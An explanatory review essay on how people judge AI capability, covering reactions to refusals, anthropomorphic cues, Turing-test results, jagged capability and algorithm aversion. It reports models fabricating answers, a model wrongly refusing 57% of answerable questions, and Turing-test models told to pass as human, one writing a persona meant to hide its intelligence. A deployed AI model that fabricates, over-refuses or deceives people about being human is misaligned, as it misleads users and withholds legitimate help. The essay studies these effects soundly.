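People dislike it even more when a system declines to answer than when it answers wrongly. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 replies each, including up to four refusals. People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong ones, then refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Refusals without a reason scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no reliable difference when they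 were more frequent. Satisfaction is not an estimate of capability, but training a model to satisfy users will tend to make it admit doubt less often.

People also did not rate a system's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions. In this experiment they were right, because half of the answers the refusing systems gave were wrong, the same share as for the system that never refused. If a system refused mainly when it would otherwise have made a mistake, its remaining answers would be more accurate, and people might learn to rate them higher.

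### Do current models show doubt in the right places?

Models from 2025 and 2026 still seem to express confidence that only loosely matches their accuracy, though the evidence is indirect. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models were often right where Step 3.5 Flash had failed, but all three got the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, wrong. The researchers also recorded made-up answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six questions are far too few to estimate an error rate, but these answers show that much more capable models can still invent an answer when they should say "I don't know".

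Larger tests of when models decline to answer have found similar results. In one cited by Nahar and colleagues, even leading models often answered questions that have no answer. Training a model to decline more often can make it refuse answerable questions too. In another test they cite, a version of Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, had the lowest rate of invented answers on the questions it attempted, but it wrongly refused 57% of the answerable ones.

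Whether a model declines to answer is a cruder signal of its confidence than how it words its answers, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. Checking the wording requires counting how often the system is right when it says it is sure and how often it is right when it says it is not. Without that count for a particular system on similar questions, a confident tone is weak evidence that its answer is correct.

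## Do human-like cues make a system seem more capable?

Besides a confident tone, a chatbot may have other human-like features, such as a first name, a pleasant voice, the use of "I", and apologies for its mistakes. These cues would mislead users who assumed that a system that resembles a person can do what a person can. In experiments so far, human-like cues often make people like a system more or think it has more of a mind, but they have much less effect on how competent people think it is.

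### Why people see minds in machines

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that lead people to treat a thing as if it had a mind. First, people know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret whatever looks or acts like a person. Second, they want to understand and predict what things do. A man whose printer keeps jamming may say that it hates him because this makes the jams seem less random. Third, they want company, which can lead a lonely person to see a pet or a gadget as a friend.

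Chatbots fit all three factors because they use language, few of their users know how they work, and they are available at any hour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) also describes an evolutionary explanation. Mistaking a rustling bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush, so people may have evolved to see minds too readily. The paper also separates two kinds of mental capacity that people attribute to things: agency, such as planning and communicating, and experience, such as pain and hunger. Of these, only agency has much to do with how capable a system is.

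A more human-like system will not necessarily seem more capable. People forget appointments and make arithmetic mistakes, and hardly anyone expects a computer to do either. A user who thinks of a system as a sort of person might therefore expect less of it at some tasks.

Human-like cues can come from the interface, such as a name, a voice or a typing animation, or from the system's language, such as its warmth or its use of "I". They can also come from other people, as when an advertisement calls the system a companion or a journalist writes that it "thinks". *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in ChatGPT's language alone, including apologies, enthusiasm and claims to have a style of its own. The list also includes logical reasoning, which is a capability as well as a cue. To test whether human-like cues mislead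 people, an experimenter has to vary the apologies and enthusiasm without changing the reasoning, which is hard to do with a chatbot.

### Warmth, voice and conversation

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, tried to separate warmth from competence. They had 115 people, mostly students, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 in more than 2,000 interactions. For 58 of them, the researchers independently set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal through instructions. These participants chatted with all nine combinations and rated each on seven-point scales. The table gives the change in their average ratings, in points.

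| Change in the chatbot | Human-likeness | Trust | Judged competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | no reliable change | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Competence, minimal to medium | no reliable change | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Competence, medium to maximal | no reliable change | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Warmth, but not competence, made the chatbot seem more human. Participants judged the chatbot's competence mainly by the competence it showed, and the effect of warmth on these judgments looks small beside the 2.5-point difference between a minimally competent chatbot and a middling one.

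But the effect of warmth is almost as large as the difference between medium and maximal competence. If the two effects add up, a cold chatbot of maximal competence would get about the same rating as a fairly warm one of medium competence. People choosing between today's leading assistants are comparing good systems, so a difference in manner could hide a real difference in ability. Warmth beyond the medium level added nothing, so a developer would gain little by making an already friendly chatbot warmer.

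Competence also affected how warm a chatbot seemed, and this effect was stronger than that of warmth on perceived competence. A chatbot of medium competence seemed 1.1 points warmer than one of minimal competence. The other 57 participants met chatbots that varied in empathy. Chatbots that showed a grasp of the user's state of mind seemed up to 0.8 points more competent, while those that claimed to share the user's feelings did not. Participants may have been right to give credit for the first kind of empathy, since an assistant is more useful if it can work out what someone means. Some of the effect of warmth may also have been justified, because the instructions about warmth covered the content of the replies as well as their tone, and warmer replies may have been more helpful.

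In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, choose a diagnosis, listen to a spoken recommendation and choose again. The researchers recorded each scripted recommendation in two synthetic voices, so the voice could change while the content stayed the same. One voice was expressive, with audible breaths and the occasional "um", and the other was low and flat. Participants rated the expressive voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but no more competent.

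The voice made no reliable difference to their decisions either. When the recommendation contradicted their first diagnosis, they changed it 46% of the time. The experiment measured the voice's effect on these changes very imprecisely, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. It gives a more precise estimate for people's confidence in their diagnosis, which the voice probably changed by less than a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The voice's effect may have been weaker because listeners found both voices fairly artificial. They may also have heard the "um" as a sign of doubt, which would have made the expressive voice seem less confident and offset the benefit of its warmth.

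Liao and Sundar found that people trust a chattier chatbot more, which seems at first to suggest the opposite. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a health assistant, and some of its answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry reports that the researchers found a conversational style weakened people's belief that machines lack intuition and a human touch. If this explains the added trust, human-like cues should make a system seem more capable mainly at tasks where people doubt machines, such as personal advice, and make little difference for arithmetic. That would fit Colombatto and Fleming's result for naming emotions.

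Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the chatbot, though, not how competent. Credibility also includes honesty and good intentions, which a friendly manner might suggest more directly than it suggests competence. A small warning icon did not make people more sceptical. Only those who clicked a button to check the answer trusted the chatbot less, and some of them may have clicked because they already had doubts.

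### What other people call it

Most people have heard someone describe an AI system before they use it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people one of three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

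People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for emotional capacities (2.15 vs. 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 vs. 4.47). Ratings for bodily capacities, such as getting tired, stayed close to 1 in every group. The cognitive capacities included reasoning, remembering and "having intelligence", so in this case a human-like description did raise something close to judged capability. The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the difference remained when the researchers left those five out.

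The same people did not trust the models' answers more. On another seven-point scale, average trust was 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. People can apparently see more of a mind in a system and still consider it a less dependable source than a good tool. In a follow-up with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to go along with self-contradictory answers, which suggests that a plain description can help people notice faults.

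Many critics of AI journalism object to everyday verbs such as "thinks" and "decides", which are subtler than calling a chatbot a companion. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording matters. They gave 718 people seven or eight pages of news articles and explainers about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. Half the packets used human-like wording, and the researchers edited it out of the other half. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the edited version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

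Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work, and whether it is good for society. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and, unlike the more common significance tests, can provide evidence that an effect is absent. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording, and for the remaining one it was inconclusive.

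This null result could just mean that people don't change their minds during one session. To check, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people alarming articles about the dangers of AI, and their views of its effect on society became clearly more negative. Hou and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments in which the wording of a description made no overall difference to how people judged AI products.

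Their experiment is less informative about judged capability, because it included no questions about what present systems can do. The closest questions were about whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The question about teachers produced the inconclusive outcome, with weak evidence that the wording did matter among people who had read about language models. With 13 outcomes, one such result could easily be chance.

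Chen and colleagues changed what people heard about language models, including the claim that the models have intentions. Hou and colleagues kept the claims the same and changed only the verbs. The two experiments suggest that a journalist who writes that a model "thinks" does little immediate harm to readers' judgement, and that telling readers the model is a companion with a mind of its own influences them more. Reading verbs like "thinks" for years might still have an effect that doesn't show up in a single session.

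### The Turing test as a test of judges

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which one is the person. Most discussion of the test is about the machine, but the results also show which cues judges take to be human and how well those cues work.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a Turing test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds an experiment with 15-minute chats. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the person. Random guessing would give 50%.

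| System | Students, 5 minutes | Online, 5 minutes | Online, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

All the language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human. The persona added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across both groups of judges, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games with the persona and 36% without it.

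Judges seldom tested anything that Turing would have called intellectual. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the style of the language, such as a typo, as the reason for a verdict. Few judges typed something bizarre or told the other party to ignore its instructions, but those who did were the most accurate. Judges also did well when they took ignorance as a sign of a human. A judge who reasons this way expects an AI system to know more than a person, so seeming human is nearly the opposite of seeming capable in this game.

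In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*) ran a similar test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They expected judges to identify the model, because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal language and is probably scarce in training data. In the 36 games, 17 judges were right at the end, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. That is too few games to show that judges were no better than chance, since the same result could easily occur if they were right 60% of the time.

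In 23 rounds, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human. The judge was right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. In lens-model terms, the judges gave heavy weight to a cue whose validity had become negative. Their habit had a sound basis, because when earlier researchers had people from one social group pose as members of another, language was the cue that most reliably gave them away. The judges did better when they looked for memories, tastes and other signs of a personal life, but those who tried this were less confident in their final verdicts.

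### People taken for machines

Whenever a judge in these games picked the machine as the human, the judge also mistook a real person for a machine. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, this happened 479 times out of 1,023. Those people may not all have seemed mechanical, because a judge who thought both parties sounded human still had to choose one.

Tests in which people judge one conversation at a time can measure separately how often they mistake machines for people and people for machines. *Who are you?* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which judges took GPT-4 with its best instructions for a human 49.7% of the time. They took real people for humans 66% of the time, so they mistook about a third of the people for machines. Listeners also make this mistake with speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), they recognised 84% of dialogues between a person and a machine but only 70%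 of dialogues between two people, so they were wrong about people nearly twice as often as about machines.

Mistaking a person for a machine is called the confederate effect, after the hidden humans, or confederates, in early Turing test contests. At a contest in 2003, each of the two confederates struck at least one judge as definitely a machine, although the chatbots of that time were crude. A judge who knows that a machine may be present has reason to be suspicious, and a real person can easily fail to match the judge's idea of a human. The judge's idea of a machine also matters. Some of Jones and Bergen's judges picked ELIZA as the person because it was sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI system to be more polite.

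### What a pass shows

Jones and Bergen reasonably argue that a machine can't pass by simple tricks alone, because the judge compares it with a real person and must find it the more human at least half the time. The same persona would not have helped ELIZA, which could not have followed the slang or kept up an invented life for 15 minutes. A pass is therefore good evidence that a system can stand in for a stranger in a short chat, a capability useful to a fraudster. But a win rate above 50% does not show that the machine is better at being human, because the people in the test had no coaching. Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

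The test is poor evidence of most other capabilities. Judges rarely tested knowledge or reasoning, and the successful personas hid both. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona for the Finnish test, with instructions to forget details, avoid balanced arguments and not understand things too quickly. It also wrote that the aim was not to appear intelligent. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models in the American test won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

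The Turing test doesn't rank systems sensibly by capability. GPT-4o could write working programs and translate between dozens of languages, but without a persona it won 21% of its games, while ELIZA, which follows keyword rules, won 23%. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a persona and 36% without one, although its knowledge was the same in both cases.

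## Can a few examples show what a system can do?

The judges in the Turing tests learned little about the machines' reasoning because they rarely asked questions that required it. Most users of AI systems have a milder version of this problem, because they see a system answer some questions and have to guess how it will do on others.

A few examples are weak evidence of how a system will do even on more questions of the same kind. A system that succeeds 55% of the time will get five out of five about one time in twenty, so five straight successes don't rule out a success rate that low. By the same standard, 20 straight successes don't rule out a rate of 86%. Both calculations assume that the examples are drawn at random from the tasks that matter, which is seldom true of demonstrations.

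If the new questions are of a different kind, the person needs some idea of which abilities occur together, as well as a count of successes.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe how people generalize from an example using a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f). This is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered another question, x′. The person's estimate before seeing the example is b(x | f), and the difference between the two estimates is how much the example changed the person's mind. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do school arithmetic but no more confident that it knows Japanese literature.

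People decide what to ask a model based on what they think it can do, so a better model can give worse results in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. One answers every arithmetic question correctly and gets everything else wrong. The other is just as good at arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus (the calculus of functions with several inputs), but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, but she trusts the second with all of mathematics, including single-variable calculus.

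Say she has 100 questions of each type. She gives the first model only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She gives the second model all 300 questions and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. Her share of correct answers has fallen from 100% to 67%, although the second model is at least as good on every question. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, she was better off with the weaker model.

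To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues drew questions from 79 tasks in two standard collections of test questions, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. Most people didn't change their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random, so later rounds favoured pairs that were more likely to change it.

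They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether people would change their minds. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, so people generalize in fairly consistent ways. For random pairs, BERT's predicted probability of a change averaged 0.46 when the answer to the first question was wrong and 0.32 when it was right. The survey answers followed the same pattern. This could be sensible, because someone who expects a system to be right most of the time should find an error more surprising than a success and learn more from it.

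Finally, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimates with the real answers of eight models. A model scores higher when people's estimates were high for the questions it got right and low for the ones it got wrong. Wrong answers count more when the user is more cautious. If she relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. The table gives the scores of four of the models.

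| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when errors counted little and last when they counted very heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But GPT-4 still ranked first at the 90% threshold, and at 99% all eight models were within 0.013 of each other. The researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order in the last column may be due to chance. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and a score near 0.38 means that people would have given the model about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. People were too optimistic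 about every model on the questions it got wrong, even the weakest model.

The beliefs in this comparison are also BERT's predictions of what people would think after one example, not what anyone said about these models. A regular user sees hundreds of examples and may do better. Still, some failures would be hard for anyone to foresee. People who saw Llama-2 correctly track which positions the players held in a football match became more confident that it could solve a second, almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

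### Human projection

One way people generalize is by assuming that what is hard or easy for people will be hard or easy for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*.

The rule works well for judging people. Suppose an able pupil solves 98% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 20%. A teacher sees one answer without knowing whose it is, and at first thinks either pupil equally likely. A failure on an easy problem has a 91% chance of coming from the weak pupil, compared with 80% for a failure on a hard problem. A success on a hard problem has an 80% chance of coming from the able pupil, compared with 55% for a success on an easy one. So the teacher is right to pay most attention to failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones.

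Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people reason about AI in the same way. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of GPT-3.5 solved 82% of them. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for people did not help predict whether GPT-3.5 would solve it.

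The 911 people who predicted the system's performance gave it an average 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, and its performance did not follow that pattern. Someone who checked only the average would have thought these people understood the system well.

People also learned from examples as the teacher does, raising their estimates more when they saw GPT-3.5 solve a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. They lowered their estimates more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, though this difference was smaller. In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux describes this as overreacting to successes on hard problems and mistakes on easy ones. Projection can therefore make people's estimates too high or too low, depending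 on which examples they see.

A new user knows almost nothing about how a system works, so "roughly like a person" is a reasonable first guess, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. Users could avoid the mistake by learning about each kind of task separately, but that would take much longer. How much harm projection does depends on how much the tasks that are hard for people differ from the tasks that are hard for the AI, which can vary between systems and subjects.

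In another experiment, participants had 60 chances to learn. They assigned mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each kind. The best plan was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

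Some of the 117 participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The others had the same AI, described as a black box. In the Morgan group, 34% handed both kinds of problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group also chose the best plan less often (55% compared with 73%). The human-like cues seem to have affected which tasks people thought the AI could do, although in the experiments on warmth and voice such cues had little effect on how competent people thought a system was.

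The practical loss was small in this case. Giving the AI all 20 final problems would yield about 13 right answers on average, compared with about 14 under the best plan. In an earlier, larger sample, the black box also reduced full delegation, but people in that sample were no more likely to choose the best plan. For the later sample, the researchers added labels showing which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. People may need to know what distinguishes two kinds of task before they can notice that a system is better at one of them.

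Projection also affects how people react to misunderstandings. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expecting parents five real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot that matches parents' questions to answers written in advance. Three of the answers were helpful and two were useless. One group saw useless answers that a person might have given by mistake, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which one to buy. The other group saw stranger ones, such as a comparison of baby foods in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both sets equally useless. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a list of articles, 49% of the first group chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. The strange errors may be less dangerous, though, because parents can easily tell that a comparison of baby foods doesn't answer a question about car seats.

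### Do errors on easy tasks count for more?

In a study at Microsoft Research, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues did not find that a system loses more users when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails equally often at hard ones. That difference would be expected if people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI.

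In one experiment, 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

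This is good evidence against a large effect on use, but not against a modest one. Even the number of errors had little effect on bids, which fell by only six cents as the failure rate rose from 10% to 50%. The experiment could have missed an effect of two or three cents, though that would be as large as the effect of two additional errors. We also can't tell from the average bid whether people learned where the tool was weak. A participant who had seen it fail at simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average unchanged.

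Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be for them, and errors on simple diagrams did hurt these ratings more. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors if the errors had been on simple diagrams, while people who follow AI more closely did not. This difference between the groups comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but it makes sense if people who follow AI have already heard that it sometimes fails at easy things.

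Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a system's pattern of strengths fits what people expect and how clearly people can see that pattern. A pocket calculator is nothing like a person, but its uneven abilities don't bother anyone because everyone knows what it can do. In their experiment, failure on the simple items was about as easy to notice as failure on the complex ones. The errors on positions in a football match follow no such visible rule. Anthis and colleagues expect errors without a visible pattern to put people off more, but they have not yet tested this.

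### Is capability still so uneven?

Much of the evidence for uneven capability concerns old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-2. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index to measure whether newer systems are less "jagged", the field's usual word for uneven. The index converts a model's score on each task into the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, capped at three in either direction, and then takes the standard deviation of those numbers. A model that differs from the human average by the same amount and in the same direction on every task scores zero.

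Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the index with two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it on the puzzles. With two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two scores, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's index was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above the average in mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so the index fell to 0.91.

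This suggests that the newer model performs more evenly across tasks, but two tasks are far too few to show it in general. Part of the fall was also to be expected, because the competition has only 15 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2, which left much less room for improvement in the mathematics than in the puzzles. Any index of this kind will shrink as models approach the maximum score on every test, even if they remain uneven at tasks the tests don't cover.

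Visual puzzles were long a standard example of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people solved a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 62% of recorded attempts, while leading systems scored below 5% when the set came out in 2025. AI has since improved a great deal on these puzzles and has probably passed the average person. The gap is still wide for physical tasks. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the same review. But this gap seldom misleads people who chat with an assistant, because few of them conclude that it could load a dishwasher. Uneven ability distorts impressions mainly when a system does well at one task and badly at another that people think goes with it.

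An AI model that beats another at one thing will usually beat it at others, which appears to contradict the idea that capability is uneven. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 tests. The median correlation between the rankings on two tests was 0.73, and it was still 0.68 when the tests came from different categories. Epoch AI adds that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations, because the newer model is better at almost everything.

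A model can be much better at some tasks than others, even when models rank in the same order on every task. For example, three models might score 90%, 80% and 70% in mathematics but 30%, 20% and 10% on puzzles. Their mathematics scores alone would be enough to rank them on both tests. But anyone who saw the best model score 90% in mathematics and expected a similar score on puzzles would be wrong by 60 points. A few examples can therefore indicate fairly well which of two models is stronger overall, while giving little indication of which tasks either can do.

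A few examples are a less reliable way to rank models of similar strength. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one large factor explains most of the differences between models' benchmark scores, but there are signs of a second, smaller factor. Models that score high on the second factor tend to be good at agentic tasks, in which a system works through many steps on its own, but weak at vision and perhaps at mathematics. Someone who chose between two leading models by testing them on a few images could therefore pick the one that is worse at agentic tasks.

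An experiment with small networks makes the imaginary calculus model more plausible. That model can do multivariable but not single-variable calculus, even though the harder subject builds on the easier one. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes training networks only on the upper layer of a two-layer task, where the upper layer depends on sums computed in the lower one. The networks became extremely accurate on ordinary examples, but they learned the lower layer unevenly and failed on some cases constructed to expose this. The gaps in the lower layer explained only part of these failures. The result shows that such gaps are possible, but not how common they are in large language models, which train on far more varied material, including plenty of single-variable calculus.

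### Do people learn the pattern?

Uneven capability would matter less if users could learn where a system is reliable. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that productivity depends on whether they can, as well as on the system's average quality. A user may get a correct answer to one prompt and a confidently wrong answer to another that looks similar, and she can't tell from an average success rate which to expect.

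Without feedback, people may not realise that they have anything to learn. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students practise a spaceship-landing video game, then watch part of each of several landings and predict whether it would succeed. When they knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 70% of the human pilots' successful landings and 66% of the failed ones, but only 62% and 54% of the AI's. The AI flew in an unfamiliar way, often touching down outside the target area and sliding into it. Participants thought they had predicted the human pilots and the AI equally well. They got no feedback between landings, much like a user who accepts a series of chatbot answers without checking any.

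With feedback, some people get better at anticipating a system's errors. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) followed people as they used a speech translation system. Users who knew the source language well or moderately well improved steadily, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. People noticed incomplete translations and garbled sounds most easily and had the most trouble detecting errors related to the topic. Seeing a transcript of the original speech helped them. Highlighting likely errors made them rely on the system too much, perhaps because they assumed everything else was correct.

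People can also catch a system's errors without learning anything about the system. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices diagnosed cancer cases with advice from an AI, and their diagnoses differed from its advice more than five times as much when the advice was wrong as when it was right. They were learning to judge the cases themselves. That skill is valuable but, as with Karl and his history questions, it wouldn't help them predict how well the AI would do on a kind of case they had never studied.

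Chatbot users have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. They use the same system for months and can ask it the same question in several ways. But they often don't find out whether an answer was right, and they choose which tasks to try. A user who decides after one failure that a system is bad at spreadsheets may never try it on another spreadsheet, and so never find out if she was wrong. Morris and colleagues propose comparing the profile of abilities that users perceive with the one that tests measure. They point out that a mismatch could mean that users don't know how to get the best from the system, or that the tests don't resemble what people use it for.

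What users learn about a system can also go out of date quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41% of the visual puzzles in Morris and colleagues' example, below the human average of 64%. A user who had correctly learned not to use it for such puzzles would have been wrong to assume the same of Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 75%.

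## When do people rate AI systems too low?

People can underrate an AI system by judging it on its predecessor's failures, as when a user avoids Gemini 3 Pro for visual puzzles because the previous model failed at them. They may also rate a system too low because they have seen it make a mistake, because its work is labeled as machine-made, or because they assume that if a machine can do a task, the task never required intelligence. But none of these always lowers ratings, and the same person can overrate a system she hasn't yet seen fail.

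### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by either a person or a statistical model. Some participants forecast how well business students would do compared with their classmates, and others ranked American states by airline passengers. The model was better at both tasks. Its forecasts correlated 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for people's forecasts, and 0.92 with the airline rankings, compared with 0.69 for people's.

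Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. This was true even of those who had watched both the model and a person make forecasts, although 610 of those 741 participants had seen the model do better. Watching a person make larger mistakes than the model didn't reliably make participants less likely to bet on people.

In the first student study, people who knew nothing of the model's record rated their confidence in it at 3.0 out of 5, and people who had seen its forecasts rated theirs at 2.5. Some of this drop was reasonable, because the researchers had called the model sophisticated and its forecasts missed a student's true percentile by 23 points on average. But participants who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own were wrong to have about as much confidence in themselves as in the model, since their own forecasts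 missed by 27 points. In the larger airline study, people who had seen both were still more confident in the model than in themselves (3.4 compared with 2.9), but seeing the model's forecasts made them less willing to bet on it. Someone who refuses to use an algorithm may therefore think better of it than the refusal suggests.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, read that the answer might be 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Some read that this advice came from other people, and others read that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, so someone who went from 143 pounds to 153 had moved 50% of the way.

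On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards a figure when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way when told the same figure came from people. The algorithm also had more influence on forecasts of hit songs (37% compared with 21%) and of romantic attraction (38% compared with 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice. Even the people who favoured the algorithm relied on it too little. In the first task, the advice was the average of 415 guesses and was one pound off, so most of them would have done better to adopt it outright.

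The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the model when they had not seen how it or the human forecaster performed. In Logg's experiments, the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of a stranger's, so some apparent distrust of machines is probably confidence in one's own judgment.

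People's preference for AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a personalized answer. MIT Sloan's examples are forecasting a product's sales and guessing the period of a painting. In such cases people favor AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, and otherwise they favor humans by 0.50. If ratings follow bell curves, a person rating the AI will give a higher score than a person rating the human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

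This result is partly true by definition, since we would expect people who think AI is more capable at a task to prefer it for that task. It also doesn't show whether they are right, because someone who prefers a doctor to a program underrates the program only if it would have done at least as well.

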